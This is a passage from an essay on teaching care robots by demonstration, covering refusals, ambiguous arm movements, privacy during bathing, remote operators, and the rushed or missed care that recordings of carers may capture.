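where the sum runs over all the recorded moments. If the man says yes before each of 200 recorded washes, every term in the sum has c = yes, and the policy's behaviour after a no doesn't affect the loss at all. A robot that stops when he says no and a robot that carries on scrubbing fit the recordings equally well. What an actual robot would do depends on how its software generalises from yes to no. Since washing always followed his answer in the recordings, it would quite possibly wash him.

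A handful of refusals would be weak evidence that a carer reliably stops when refused. If the recordings include three refusals and the carer stops each time, a carer who overrides 63% of refusals would still produce that record about one time in twenty. Ruling out a carer who overrides one refusal in ten, at the same level of confidence, takes 29 refusals, all of them respected. Ruling out one who overrides one in a hundred takes 299. These figures assume that the refusals are independent and that the learner recognises each one.

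The manikins in OpenRoboCare cannot refuse care, and the healthy adults in the Carnegie Mellon bathing recordings had volunteered to be washed, so both sets of demonstrations lack refusals. Wu and colleagues describe a wider problem in which the people who most need physical help from robots appear least often in the datasets. Researchers could ask healthy volunteers to refuse on cue, but the volunteers would probably say no clearly and at a convenient moment, which real care recipients often don't do.

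### An arm pulled away

The carer is halfway up the man's forearm when he pulls his arm away.

| Why he pulls away | What else she might notice | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| The cloth hurts | He winces, or the skin is bruised | Stop, ask where it hurts, and go on more gently if he agrees |
| He wants her to stop | He turns his head away or says no | Stop, and ask whether she should come back later |
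| A spasm moved his arm | The movement is sudden and he looks surprised | Keep the arm clear of the bed rail and wait for the spasm to pass |
| He is helping | He holds the arm up | Wash underneath it |

A motion-capture file might show nearly the same arm path in all four cases. Clinical scales do not separate them either. *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads* describes a scale on which observers rate 13 behaviours as resistance to care, including "pull away". But *Pain Cues in People With Dementia*, a review, reports that pulling or moving away is associated with overall ratings of pain. Similarly, *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2025) lists stiffening as a form of refusal, while *Could negative behaviors by patients with dementia be positive communication?*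 cites strong evidence that rigidity indicates pain in people who cannot report it. An observer using both kinds of scale might record the same tug as both resistance and pain, and both might be correct, since pain is a good reason to refuse care.

*How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* points out that the word "refusal" implies a deliberate act, and that other researchers instead describe the same behaviour as meaningful communication provoked by the care itself.

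Spasms are a further difficulty because they are not signs of what the person wants. Madan, Jenamani and colleagues (2022) describe a man they call Morgan in *SPARCS*, a framework for designing caregiving robots. Morgan has been quadriplegic and mute since a stroke. He has occasional spasms, and his bathroom is so small that his limbs can hit the walls. A robot that let go of his arm whenever it jerked might injure him.

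The carer can stop washing before she knows why the man pulled away, but she needs to know why before she starts again. Let p be the probability that he pulled away because he was in pain or was refusing to be washed. Suppose that continuing in either case does 20 units of harm, and that pausing needlessly does 1. Continuing then does 20p units of harm on average and pausing does 1 − p, so pausing is better whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5%. A robot could follow this rule without being good at interpreting arm movements. But someone has to choose the figure of 20, and people who have had others wash them are better placed to do so than a programmer.

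Research on robots that dress people has mostly treated arm movement as a technical obstacle, and many systems require the person to hold still. In *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to cope with "non-cooperative" movements, such as scratching an itch. They first trained it in simulation on motionless arms, then refined it with data from 192 trials in which eight people aged 21 to 29 performed eight kinds of arm movement. During refinement, they rewarded progress in getting the sleeve up the arm and penalised excessive force. To estimate progress, they trained a model on labelled pairs of images. A vision-language model supplied half the labels by judging which image better showed the jacket on the arm, and the other half marked the later image from the same trial as better.

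In tests with 12 participants, the robot covered 85% of the arm's length on average. That is an improvement for someone who wants the jacket on but can't keep still. However, nothing in the reward favours stopping if the person changes his mind. The robot's score falls when he pulls his arm out of the sleeve and rises again when the sleeve goes back on.

*Dressing in Motion* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns to dress people from demonstrations in which the arm stays still. A separate tracking step estimates how the uncovered part of the arm has moved and shifts the robot's planned path to match. In a study with nine participants, the system gave people more freedom of movement and more comfort than the alternatives did. Because the demonstrations contain no responses to a moving arm, the researchers wrote that part of the robot's policy, π(a | s, c), themselves.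 Their rule is to follow the arm, so the robot would keep following with the sleeve even if someone withdrew their arm in protest.

### Learning from a push

A person can also push the robot instead of pulling away from it. Most robots that yield to a push return to their original plan as soon as the person lets go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, built one that treats the push as a correction and changes the rest of its movement. They assume that the person wants the robot to maximise

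reward = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

Here φ is a list of measurable features of the task, such as a cup's height above the table and its tilt. The weights θ express how much the person cares about each feature, and u is the person's push. The last term penalizes pushing, because people would rather not have to correct the robot. Only the person knows θ, so each push gives the robot evidence about it.

In the first experiment, ten people corrected a robot arm that was carrying a cup badly, for instance over a laptop. They spent less time and effort when the robot learned from their corrections than when it merely yielded to them. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot 5.10 for understanding how they wanted the task done, compared with 1.70 for the yielding one. They did not find the learning robot any more predictable.

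People's pushes can also change things unintentionally. Someone who presses the cup down towards the table may tilt it by accident, and the robot may infer that they like it tilted. Losey and colleagues therefore tried updating only the feature that the push had changed most. In a second experiment, with 12 people, this led to fewer updates in the wrong direction. The robot also learned better when both the height and the tilt were wrong, but when only the height was wrong, it ended up with a less accurate height. At the bedside, a man might shove the cloth off his bruise and happen to send it towards his wrist. The robot should learn to avoid the bruise, not to spend longer on his wrist.

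These experiments tested whether a robot can interpret a correction, not whether it can discover what somebody wants, because the researchers chose the "true" objective themselves and showed participants the path the cup should take. All the participants were between 18 and 34, and all but one had a technical background. One remarked that the robot changed its behaviour "if I pushed it hard enough", which a man weak from a fortnight in bed would struggle to do. The method also assumes that pushes are intentional, so it would mistake one of Morgan's spasms for a correction.

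The choice of features is a further limit, because every value of θ describes some way of carrying the cup and none means leaving it where it is. If a bathing robot were built the same way, the man's pushes could change how it washed him but could never make it stop. A designer would have to include "no wash" among the options and decide what kind of push counts as evidence for it. A stop button would be simpler, but it would only help people who can reach it.

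### Control over a meal

Control is easier to see in feeding, because the person being fed has to do part of the task. When Morgan wants a bite, he turns towards his carer. A robot that copied only the fork's movement would bring food at the carer's average pace, and Morgan would no longer control the timing.

Madan and colleagues suggest that people may want different amounts of control in different tasks. A person might always prefer a slow robot, for example, but want it to make more decisions in one activity than in another. They offer this as an illustration and do not measure how much control people want. One setting for every task would be awkward for Morgan, who would like to do some activities by himself, partly to feel more independent and partly to spare his partner, who has hardly any time for her own needs.

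A robot can also take control away from a person while succeeding at the task. Madan and colleagues tested ways of bringing food to a woman they call Natalia, using measurements of how far she could move her neck. One method delivered the food to a fixed position. Another chose a position within her range of movement and close to where she was already facing. Both had high success rates, which alone would not have shown that the fixed position made her do more of the adapting by requiring her to move her neck more.

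They also compared models that predict which food a person wants next, and the most accurate model also received the highest satisfaction ratings. An accurate prediction could save a person who cannot speak from having to indicate every mouthful. This is compatible with deference as long as the person can still refuse the food offered.

### Training carers to bathe people who refuse

Carers also have to learn deference, and researchers have tried to teach them something close to it. In 2004, Sloane and colleagues published a randomised trial in nursing homes of two ways to bathe people with dementia, a person-centred shower and a towel bath in bed. The nursing assistants learned to plan each bath around the resident's preferences and comfort, and to avoid common provocations such as starting a task without telling the resident. Aggressive behaviour fell by 53% among residents who had the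 showers and 60% among those who had the towel baths.

Those figures compare the residents with themselves before the training. The comparison with usual care is less clear. NICE's *Dementia Appendix G* (2017), an evidence review from England's health guidance body, estimates that residents in the shower group spent 8.9 percentage points less of their time agitated or aggressive, with a plausible range from 23.4 points less to 5.6 points more. For the towel bath, the estimate is 11.2 points less, with a range from 23.9 less to 1.5 more. Each group had only 24 or 25 residents, and NICE rated the evidence as low quality. A later trial by Gozalo and colleagues, with 240 residents, did find a statistically significant reduction.

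The researchers turned their work into a training video, *Bathing Without a Battle*, and sent it to more than 15,000 American nursing homes. It shows real residents resisting one approach to bathing and then accepting another. A robot would need paired footage like this to learn how a carer's behaviour affects a person's response, because the resident stays the same while the carer's approach changes.

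But a resident who stops resisting may not have got what she wanted. Morris, McCloskey and colleagues (2026) analysed the video's language in *Clean, Pleasant, Governed* and argue that the video treats cleanliness as a fixed goal and refusals as problems to overcome. In one scene, a resident says that she does not want a bath. The assistant offers her "a wash up" instead, the resident accepts, and the narrator calls this skilful. We can't tell from the footage whether the assistant found out what the woman wanted, perhaps a wash at the sink instead of in the tub, or just gave the bath she had refused a different name.

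Morris and colleagues do not argue that carers should abandon every wash that someone resists, because infection and damaged skin are serious. Their study examines what the video teaches, not what carers did after watching it. Still, their criticism applies to any robot trained to reduce agitation. The robot would score equally well whether it stopped when people asked or became good at persuading them to accept the wash. Like the robot with the cup, it could learn to change how it washes someone without learning to leave them alone.

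*Reduction of Behavioral Psychological Symptoms of Dementia by Multimodal Comprehensive Care* suggests gentler care need not take longer. It describes a 93-year-old hospital patient with advanced dementia who was aggressive for 24.5% of a six-minute nappy change. When staff used a method called Humanitude, with more talking, touch and eye contact, the change took just over two minutes and she showed no aggression. However, this was one patient, and she was receiving treatment for abscesses on her abdomen, so she may have been in less pain the second time.

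A broader review by Backhouse and colleagues, which draws on 71 sources and 15 interviews, helps to explain such results. It concludes that people with dementia are more likely to accept help when they trust the carer and feel safe, and that a sense of control contributes to both. The researchers rated only six of the sources highly for rigour. If the review's conclusion is right, a demonstration of one successful bath may leave out much of what made it succeed. For example, the resident may have accepted the cloth because the same carer had previously stopped when he asked her to.

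### When only the carer demonstrates

In teaching by demonstration, the carer usually shows the robot what to do. A 2026 protocol by Moorman and colleagues, which contains no results, describes a plan to study this in a realistic home with care providers who have no background in robotics. On the first visit, some participants will learn how to break a task into skills that a robot can reuse. On the second, they will teach with the help of automated feedback, which includes watching the robot perform what it has learned. On the third, they will choose their own tasks. The researchers will measure how much of each task the robot completes, how well participants predict its performance, and how they rate the experience.

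All the participants will be caregivers for older adults, but the protocol gives older adults no part in choosing or demonstrating the tasks. That matters little when the task is stacking plastic boxes, although it would matter a great deal if the task were bathing someone.

Suppose a carer's choices maximise a weighted sum of the man's wishes and her own:

w × (what he wants) + (1 − w) × (what she wants)

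Suppose a system tries to learn from motion demonstrations how much weight a caregiver gives to the wishes of the man she washes. If both of them want the wash at eight o'clock, a wash at eight is consistent with any weight. The system can estimate the weight only from mornings when they disagree, for example when he would rather wait until ten but her shift ends at nine. It also has to know what he wanted on those mornings, and he may not have bothered to say. Even a perfect estimate would describe how much weight she gives his wishes, which may be less than he thinks they deserve.

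Such disagreements seem common. Stegner and Mutlu cite a study by Alaiad and Zhou in which carers and care recipients wanted robots to do different tasks. They also cite a trial of a robot for older adults with cognitive impairments, in which the users enjoyed the robot and their relatives wanted to set it up and control it.

SPARCS keeps one model of the care recipient's intentions and preferences and another of the carer's. Keeping them separate at least makes it clear to developers who have recorded only carers that they have no data for the recipient's model. Wu and colleagues' caregiving system treats user preferences as soft constraints, which the robot may relax when it cannot otherwise act safely or complete the skill. That is reasonable for "don't block the television", but "don't touch me" should be harder to override, with exceptions for emergencies such as a fall.

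### Recordings of real care

A defender of demonstrations could reply that all these gaps come from recording the wrong people, and that recordings of carers with people who actually need care will include refusals, hesitations and the carers' responses to them.

The existing footage supports this reply. Backhouse and colleagues filmed 26 care interactions lasting about three hours in total, and found refusals in roughly 14 of the 44 five-minute sections (32%). If each of those sections held one refusal, capturing 299 refusals would take about 64 hours of film, which a funded project could easily record. People can also label such footage fairly consistently. Two researchers who independently rated some of the sections agreed strongly on the duration of refusals and moderately on their intensity. In *Behavioral Patterns of Care Providers and Resistiveness to Care*, Kim, Lee and colleagues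 (2020) used 70 videos of 23 people with dementia receiving oral care, and coded 22 kinds of carer behaviour and 13 kinds of resistance.

Most of the carers Backhouse and colleagues filmed were unhurried and attentive. They invited people to take part, waited while people did things for themselves and reassured anyone who seemed unsure. A robot that learned to respond in these ways from recordings alone would have learned a good deal of deference.

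It would also learn from the other carers. In one film, a woman tries to clean her mother's or mother-in-law's teeth. The older woman says "be quickly then" but twice lets go of the toothbrush and twice says "I don't want to". The carer keeps trying. The older woman briefly opens her mouth, then shouts "don't do it", and after two minutes she walks out with her teeth uncleaned. A policy trained on this film by behavioural cloning would learn to continue after a refusal. To prevent that, someone has to mark where the carer should have stopped, and the norm then comes from that person.

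Backhouse and colleagues suspect that the carer's persistence helped to produce the mixed signals. If so, the signal c depends partly on what the carer has just done. A robot that moves, sounds and waits differently than the carer would provoke different signals, some of which might not appear in the recordings. Developers would also need to film the robot with care recipients, starting with tasks that are easy to stop, such as combing hair.

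The films also have narrower limitations. The people in them had volunteered, and the carers chose activities they thought neither person would mind having recorded. The recordings include no baths because the researchers filmed only people who were wearing at least their underwear. Ethical restrictions prevent the researchers from sharing the raw recordings, but they can provide anonymised transcripts.

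## Privacy

A carer giving a man a bed bath protects his privacy by covering his body and looking away from it. She treats the room as his by knocking and waiting outside. She takes no photographs, and afterwards she doesn't tell others what she saw.

Motion recordings capture some privacy norms better than others. Covering someone and knocking on a door are movements, so a recording can show them. Looking away shows up only if a sensor tracks the carer's gaze, and a recording of a bath can't show whether the carer keeps quiet about it afterwards. Collecting demonstrations to train a robot may also intrude on people's privacy, because recording intimate care exposes the person receiving it.

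### Covering the body

A video of the bath shows which parts of the man are bare and for how long. Suppose the carer washes each arm for three minutes and each leg for four. Doctors who treat burns count an arm as about 9% of the skin and a leg as about 18%. If she keeps all four limbs uncovered throughout, about 54% of his skin is bare for 14 minutes. Multiplying the two gives about 756 percent-minutes of exposure. If she uncovers each limb only while she washes it, the total is about 198. A learner could easily detect a difference that large and copy the carer's method.

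Area is a poor measure of modesty, though. The groin is only about 1% of the skin, so a robot that minimised bare skin would cover a forearm first. A better measure gives each part of the body its own weight:

exposure = Σ wᵢ × tᵢ

Here tᵢ is how long part i is bare, and wᵢ is how much that matters. Inverse reinforcement learning could estimate the weights from how much effort the carer puts into covering each part. If she spends five seconds covering a thigh during a pause but leaves a forearm bare, the thigh probably has the higher weight, unless she is only keeping him warm. But this method can estimate weights only for the parts of the body that the recordings show.

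### Which doors to knock on

Demonstrations can also show the carer stopping at the door, knocking, waiting and going in. As with other requests, a robot can learn to wait for the answer only if the man sometimes says "not yet" in the demonstrations. It also has to learn which doors to knock on.

*Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) begins with a privacy norm that applies when a household robot enters a bathroom where someone may be, but not when it enters the kitchen.

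The obvious way to teach the difference is to add facts about the surroundings to the robot's description of its situation. This quickly becomes expensive. Ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the light is on or the water is running, multiply the number of situations by 1,024 and the cost of the main calculation by about a million. Guo and colleagues instead keep the state of the task, s, apart from the context, c, which determines which norms apply. The robot then maximises a weighted sum:

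reward(s, c) = Σ αₖ(s, c) × Rₖ(s)

R₀ is the reward for the task, and each other Rₖ is the reward for complying with one norm. The weights α measure how strongly each applies at the moment, and they add up to 1. The learner adjusts the rewards and weights together to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The work of learning now grows only in proportion to the number of norms.

Suppose a robot needs to fetch a towel from the bathroom. Going in scores 10 for the task and −20 for privacy. If the light is on and the water is running, the learned weights might be 0.2 for the task and 0.8 for privacy, so the weighted total for going in is 2 − 16 = −14 and the robot stays out. If the room is dark and the door is open, the weights might be 0.95 and 0.05, so the total is 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 and the robot fetches the towel.

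Guo and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, neither of which involved a bathroom. In one, a waiter had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach the kitchen, serving guests who wanted something and avoiding the others. In the other, a supply car followed a marathon runner and had to visit a supply station only if the runner stopped there to rest. A computer generated 500 demonstrations for each task.

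Early in training, the waiter approached guests whether or not they needed anything. It learned to leave people alone only later, and its behaviour eventually matched the demonstrator's. The car learned to help the runner as often as the demonstrator did and seldom intruded. Guo and colleagues also compared their method with three standard forms of inverse reinforcement learning. With one supply station, every method learned to help, but two of the three standard methods did not learn to stay away when the runner needed nothing. With five stations, those two were too slow to test, and the third learned to help less well than the new method.

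Demonstrations can therefore teach when a norm applies as well as what it requires, at least in a small artificial world where someone has chosen the right facts to include in c. If c contained only the type of room, the robot would walk in on a man who washes at the kitchen sink because he can't manage the stairs.

The method also assumes that nothing the robot does affects the context. That holds for a robot waiter, since guests get thirsty whatever it does, but it doesn't hold for knocking. A carer knocks because she doesn't know whether the man is dressed, and his answer changes what she may do next. If a robot opened the bathroom door to find out whether the privacy norm applied, it would break the norm by doing so.

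The carer goes home after the man's bath, which gives him more privacy than knocking or anything else she does at the door. A robot that lives in his bedroom has to wait somewhere until the next wash. Recordings of the carer's visits could not show where it should wait, because they would end when she left.

### Looking away

While the man washes himself behind the towel, the carer looks at the window. Motion capture would record which way her head points, but she could turn her head and still watch from the corner of her eye. Eye-tracking glasses would record where she looks. If she looked at him 80% of the time while she washed his arm and 5% while he washed himself, a learner would have good evidence that she was avoiding something. But such glasses usually film whatever is in front of the wearer, so during that 5% they would film the man behind the towel.

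A robot that copied the caregiver's gaze perfectly might still not protect the man's privacy. Many robots have cameras on their wrists or chests as well as their heads, and a camera that covers 200 degrees still has him in view after turning 90 degrees away. The robot could switch its cameras off while facing him, but he would have no way of knowing they were off.

When the carer turns her head, she stops seeing the man in her care and shows him that she can't see. A robot could do both by closing a shutter over each lens. It would then need another way to detect if he slipped, such as a microphone or a pressure sensor in the mattress. The carer does this by listening, which a recording of her movements would not show.

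### What happens to the information

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, summarises the theory. The norms of the setting where people share information govern who may receive it, in what form and for what purpose. Sharing information violates privacy when it breaks those norms, not merely because the information is sensitive. According to *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), which applies the theory to voice assistants for older adults, neither secrecy nor informed consent is enough to secure privacy in this sense.

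The theory describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, its type and the terms on which it is shared. Suppose the carer finds the bruise on the man's arm.

| Who learns about the bruise | On what terms | Does the setting warrant it? |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse on the next shift | So that someone can treat it | Yes, and keeping quiet would be a failure of care |
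| His daughter | She has asked how he is | It depends on whether he wants her to know |
| A neighbour | As gossip | No |
| A robotics company | In stored video, to train other robots | Bedside care has no settled answer |

A robot should therefore not learn the rule "never repeat anything". But a carer who tells only the nurse and one who also tells the neighbour may wash the man in exactly the same way. To distinguish them, a developer would have to record their conversations after work, which would intrude on their privacy and that of everyone they talked to.

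Researchers could instead ask people what they expect, but this may not be enough. *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) criticises researchers who use surveys or the text of privacy laws as substitutes for privacy norms. In Nissenbaum's theory, these norms carry moral weight because they support the purposes of the setting. People on a ward where carers gossip might well say they expect it, but the gossip would still damage care because patients who expected it would hide embarrassing symptoms.

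Some researchers would supplement the theory for AI systems, and others would discard it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an AI agent may operate in many settings at once and help to shape their norms, which can make the relevant norms hard to identify in advance. A bathing robot's video could easily belong to several settings, since it might guide the wash, help an engineer find a fault and train next year's model.

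A robot might also work out things nobody told it. If it kept images from every bath, it could notice that the man was losing weight before he told anyone. *Position: Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inferential privacy problem and proposes that robots learn each person's privacy norms through interaction. That could work for preferences, such as whether the man wants his daughter to know about the bruise. But if the robot learned this only when he complained, his daughter would already know, so it would have to say nothing to her until he had agreed.

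A human carer can't demonstrate how a robot should handle stored video, because her own work produces none. A week after bathing someone, she remembers it only vaguely, and nobody else can replay her memory. She never has to decide how long to keep footage, who may watch it or whether to use it to train another carer. Better sensors would not capture these decisions, because she never makes them.

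### The most private parts are missing

The bathing dataset that Lakshmipathy and colleagues recorded with force-sensing gloves contains no recordings of anyone washing the chest or pelvic region. They attribute this to ethics board restrictions. Their list of captures includes 60 of arms, 12 of backs and one of a face.

The volunteers sat on a stool surrounded by 20 cameras. The researchers encouraged them to wear summer clothes that left as much of their limbs bare as possible, and the clinicians washed over the clothes where they could not reach skin. The clothes therefore covered the volunteers as a towel would in a real bath. The recordings may show how clinicians wash a bare arm, but they are a poor source for learning how clinicians keep a naked person covered.

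The missing recordings leave the exposure formula's weights for the chest and groin undetermined. A learner could guess them from nearby areas such as the back and thigh, but how much people mind being exposed changes abruptly at the edge of their underwear. The films of dementia care by Backhouse and colleagues have a similar gap because everyone in them kept their underwear on.

The ethics board was itself following a privacy norm. Healthy volunteers didn't need to be washed, so the only reason to expose them would have been to collect data. A patient does need to be washed, but that doesn't require 20 cameras.

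Recordings can be revealing even without video. Lakshmipathy and colleagues used the markers to reconstruct each volunteer's body as a three-dimensional figure, and they plan to release their materials publicly. These smooth figures are much less embarrassing than film, but each still approximates the body of one of only six people.

### The carers' own data

Using manikins protects patients but not the carers who demonstrate. Eide and Holt (2026) discuss OpenRoboCare's manikin recordings under European data-protection law in *CRAB-H*, a company's draft scheme for certifying healthcare robots. The therapists can still be identified from the video and from the data on their body positions. The recordings are still personal data even if codes replace names, so anyone who downloads and analyses them needs a legal basis.

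The draft treats all video of patients as special-category data, a class that includes health information and has stricter legal protection. For a robot that moves people between a bed and a wheelchair, the draft would limit continuous video to the transfer, typically less than 90 seconds, and forbid storage without renewed consent. This is a proposal, not law, but it shows how privacy rules can remove evidence of privacy norms. A clip of only the transfer would leave out the knock and the question beforehand, and the blanket the carer puts over the person's knees afterwards.

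### Remote operators in people's homes

Household robots already raise a version of the collection problem. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company, opened a robot cleaning service to 1,000 households in 2026, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that one employee controls each robot from the company's premises and watches its live camera feed throughout the visit. Tau says it checks the operators' backgrounds.

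Tau also uses data from these visits to train more independent robots, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes *MIT Technology Review*'s test of the service. For tasks such as making beds and folding laundry, the operator performs the movements and sensors transmit them for the robot to copy. Making a customer's bed this way involves a motion demonstration in the customer's bedroom with the camera on.

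The company 1X sells a humanoid called Neo for $20,000. Merritt (2025) explains in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that for complicated chores, the customer must let an employee in a virtual-reality headset control the robot and see through its cameras. Neo did nothing autonomously in a test with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. *PC Gamer* quotes the company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, on the bargain customers accept: "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better."

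1X offers safeguards. PC Gamer reports that owners can schedule the remote sessions and block Neo from chosen areas, and that the company can blur residents on the operator's screen. Neo's ears light up blue when an operator takes over, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) notes that customers can also opt out of contributing training data. But privacy lawyer Kathleen McGee told TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on someone's sensitive data, it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind" the result.

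Most of these safeguards for cleaning robots would not work for care robots. An owner can keep a robot out of the bathroom while it vacuums, but not when it has to bathe someone there. Blurring the residents still lets an operator load a dishwasher, but an operator could not safely wash a person whose image was blurred. The blue light would still be useful because it shows the man that someone is watching, but he may also want to know who.

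According to BGR, defenders of these robots point out that people already let housekeepers and plumbers see into their homes. Contextual integrity helps explain why the comparison falls short. When a human carer washes the man, one person sees him, and he can see her. A remote operator is a recipient of information whom he can't see, and stored video could reach people neither of them will ever meet.

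Some of those others may be intruders. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* describes an investigation by *The Verge* in which a security researcher accessed 13 million conversations, apparently from every active robot the company had sold. The same weakness in a bathing robot's storage would expose recordings of people being bathed, a much worse breach of privacy.

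PYMNTS describes a rival cleaning service, Gatsby, whose robots work without a live operator. Removing the operator means one fewer person can watch, but a robot can still store video and send it to its maker.

### Collecting less, or stating the norm

Hiring actors to play patients would avoid recording people who are ill or unable to consent. Actors can also ask the carer to turn round. But someone willing to undress for a camera may feel little of a patient's embarrassment, and the carer may notice and take less care with the towel. Actors also might not fill the gap in the bathing dataset, since the board's restrictions already applied to consenting adults. The actors could wear swimming costumes, and carers could be told to treat the costumes as bare skin. The carers would then be following an instruction, but how they handled the towel would still be worth recording.

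In simulation, a robot can practise drawing a sheet over a virtual body thousands of times, and drop it, without exposing a real person. But uncovering the virtual body counts as a mistake only if a programmer has set a penalty for it, with a weight for each part of the body. Simulation can therefore teach the skill of covering someone once people have supplied the norm. The skill may also transfer badly, because real cloth snags and real people move.

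Depth cameras record the distance to each surface instead of its colour, so they capture the position of a blanket without producing an ordinary picture. This is a sensible compromise for learning when carers cover people. Depth data still show the shape of the body, as the reconstructed figures in the bathing dataset do. They also leave out the bruise on the man's arm, so a robot trained on depth alone might hurt him even while protecting his modesty.

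Motion sensors worn by the carer are even more private because they produce no image of the resident. Eide and Holt describe a dataset called SONAR, in which 14 professional carers wore such sensors for 61.7 hours while performing 23 nursing-home activities. However, these sensors can't show whether the carer drew the sheet up or where she looked. They protect residents' privacy partly by leaving out the evidence a robot would need to learn about privacy.

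A robot can be given written rules without anyone being filmed. A rule about drawing the curtain is easy to write, and the benchmark NormAct already includes privacy tasks. Rules are worse at conveying the details of covering someone, such as how to move a towel along a leg without letting it slip. It makes sense to demonstrate these on clothed volunteers or manikins. No carer can demonstrate what the robot should do with its cameras, so someone has to decide. The robot might close the camera shutters before the man uncovers himself, store no images of the wash, and admit a remote operator only if he has agreed to one that day. The man could check the shutters by looking at the lenses, and an inspector could check the other two measures in the robot's records.

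## When carers' usual practice is not good care

The carer in the bed bath example knocks, waits for an answer and keeps the man covered. Many real carers have several other people waiting, and on a bad morning they skip some of these steps. A robot trained on recordings of those carers would learn the shortcuts too.

Roboticists who build norm-following robots often assume the norms are good. *Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* (2023) reports that people in earlier experiments viewed robots more positively when the robots followed social norms, although each experiment covered only a specific scenario. But people may also like a robot for following a norm that harms somebody else.

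### Seven objections

In 2023, two philosophers of technology challenged the assumption that norms represent good behaviour for robots to learn. They argue that people can expect bad things of one another. They raise seven objections, which this section illustrates with invented examples from care.

| Objection | What it could mean in care |
|---|---|
| A norm may belong to only one group | A robot follows its designers' ideas of modesty and uncovers a woman's hair |
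| Experts may impose norms on other people | A robot presses a man to bathe daily because clinicians think he should |
| A majority may override everyone else | Most residents like an early wash, so the robot wakes the one who doesn't |
| People may follow a norm they privately dislike | Every aide calls the residents "sweetie", and each thinks the others approve |
| An old habit may be easier than a better one | Staff agree that they should ask first, and carry on not asking |
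| Norms go out of date | A robot enforces a visiting rule that the ward has dropped |
| Robots can change norms | Staff stop sitting with residents because the robot is there |

Some of these objections apply to any source of norms. A committee writing rules could just as easily be paternalistic or ignore a minority.

Private dislike of a norm is a harder problem for demonstrations, because it doesn't show in behaviour. The philosophers cite research by Prentice and Miller on students who drank heavily because each wrongly thought the others approved. A robot trained by watching those students would learn a norm that many of them wanted to drop, and by following it would make the norm look more popular than it was. In principle this is the strongest of the seven objections, but the philosophers offer no evidence of such hidden dislike in physical care.

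The point about old habits is less surprising and much better supported by evidence from care. Large numbers of nurses have said they leave out things they consider necessary.

The philosophers want researchers to keep pursuing norm-following robots. They recommend, among other things, asking people in group discussions whether they endorse a norm or follow it only because they think others expect them to, a distinction that recorded movement could not show.

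### What carers leave out

Ausserhofer, Zander and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of nursing care left undone in European hospitals*, analysed a survey of 33,659 nurses in 12 countries. The nurses marked which of 13 listed activities had been necessary on their last shift but left undone for lack of time. On average across the hospitals, 53% marked comforting or talking with patients. Only 10% marked pain management and 9% treatments and procedures.

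Ausserhofer and colleagues suggest that nurses informally rank their tasks, with urgent physical needs near the top. That is sensible when time is short. But a robot that judged an action's importance by how often nurses did it would conclude that conversation hardly matters, even though the nurses had marked it as necessary.

The survey dates from 2009 and 2010, but the problem has persisted. *Nursing Practice Environments and Professional and Care-Related Outcomes in Portuguese Emergency Services* found comforting and talking among the activities nurses most often missed in both 2018 and 2022. In 2022, only 6.7% of the nurses said they had completed all necessary care on their last shift. Sarpong, Gent and colleagues (2026), in *Missed Care Prevalence and Associated Factors in Acute Care Settings*, combined 45 studies and estimated that nurses missed emotional support 33% of the time and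 bathing 31%. Results varied so widely between the studies that these averages are a poor guide to any one hospital.

Care aides, who do most of the hands-on work in nursing homes, also report rushing. In *Association of Work Environment With Missed and Rushed Care Tasks*, Song, Hoben and colleagues (2020) asked 4,016 care aides in western Canada about their last shift.

| Task | Aides who rushed it | Aides who left it undone |
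|---|---|---|
| Talking with residents | 49.2% | 32.7% |
| Dressing | 44.7% | 5.3% |
| Toileting | 42.3% | 9.5% |
| Mouth care | 39.3% | 14.1% |
| Bathing | 38.0% | 7.1% |

For someone collecting demonstrations, rushing is a worse problem than omission. When an aide skips a bath, the robot has no recording to learn from, but when she rushes one, the recording enters the dataset and looks like any other bath. More than five times as many aides rushed bathing as left it undone. Omitting conversation can do the same damage, because the robot still gets a complete recording of a bath, but one in which nobody spoke.

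These are self-reports, and an aide's idea of rushing may not match the resident's. Bridges, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Hospital nurse staffing and staff–patient interactions*, used trained observers instead. The observers rated 3,076 interactions between staff and patients on six wards in two English hospitals and judged 10% negative. The odds of a negative interaction were 2.8 times as high when each nurse had eight or more patients as when each had between six and eight, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 7.2.

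A developer's choice of shift could therefore matter a great deal. When the wards had plenty of both nurses and assistants, 3% of the nursing staff's interactions were negative, compared with 15% when there were plenty of assistants but few nurses.

The odds of a negative interaction were also lower when visitors were present, at about an eighth of what they were otherwise. Perhaps staff behave better when watched, in which case a camera might improve the behaviour it records, which would be welcome for teaching a robot. But *Reliability, feasibility, and validity of the quality of interactions schedule (QuIS)* reports that some staff felt more constrained and less chatty under observation, so a camera might also reduce the friendly talk that carers already tend to leave out.

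### Care that controls people

Carers can also follow a ward's norms faithfully when the norms themselves are bad.

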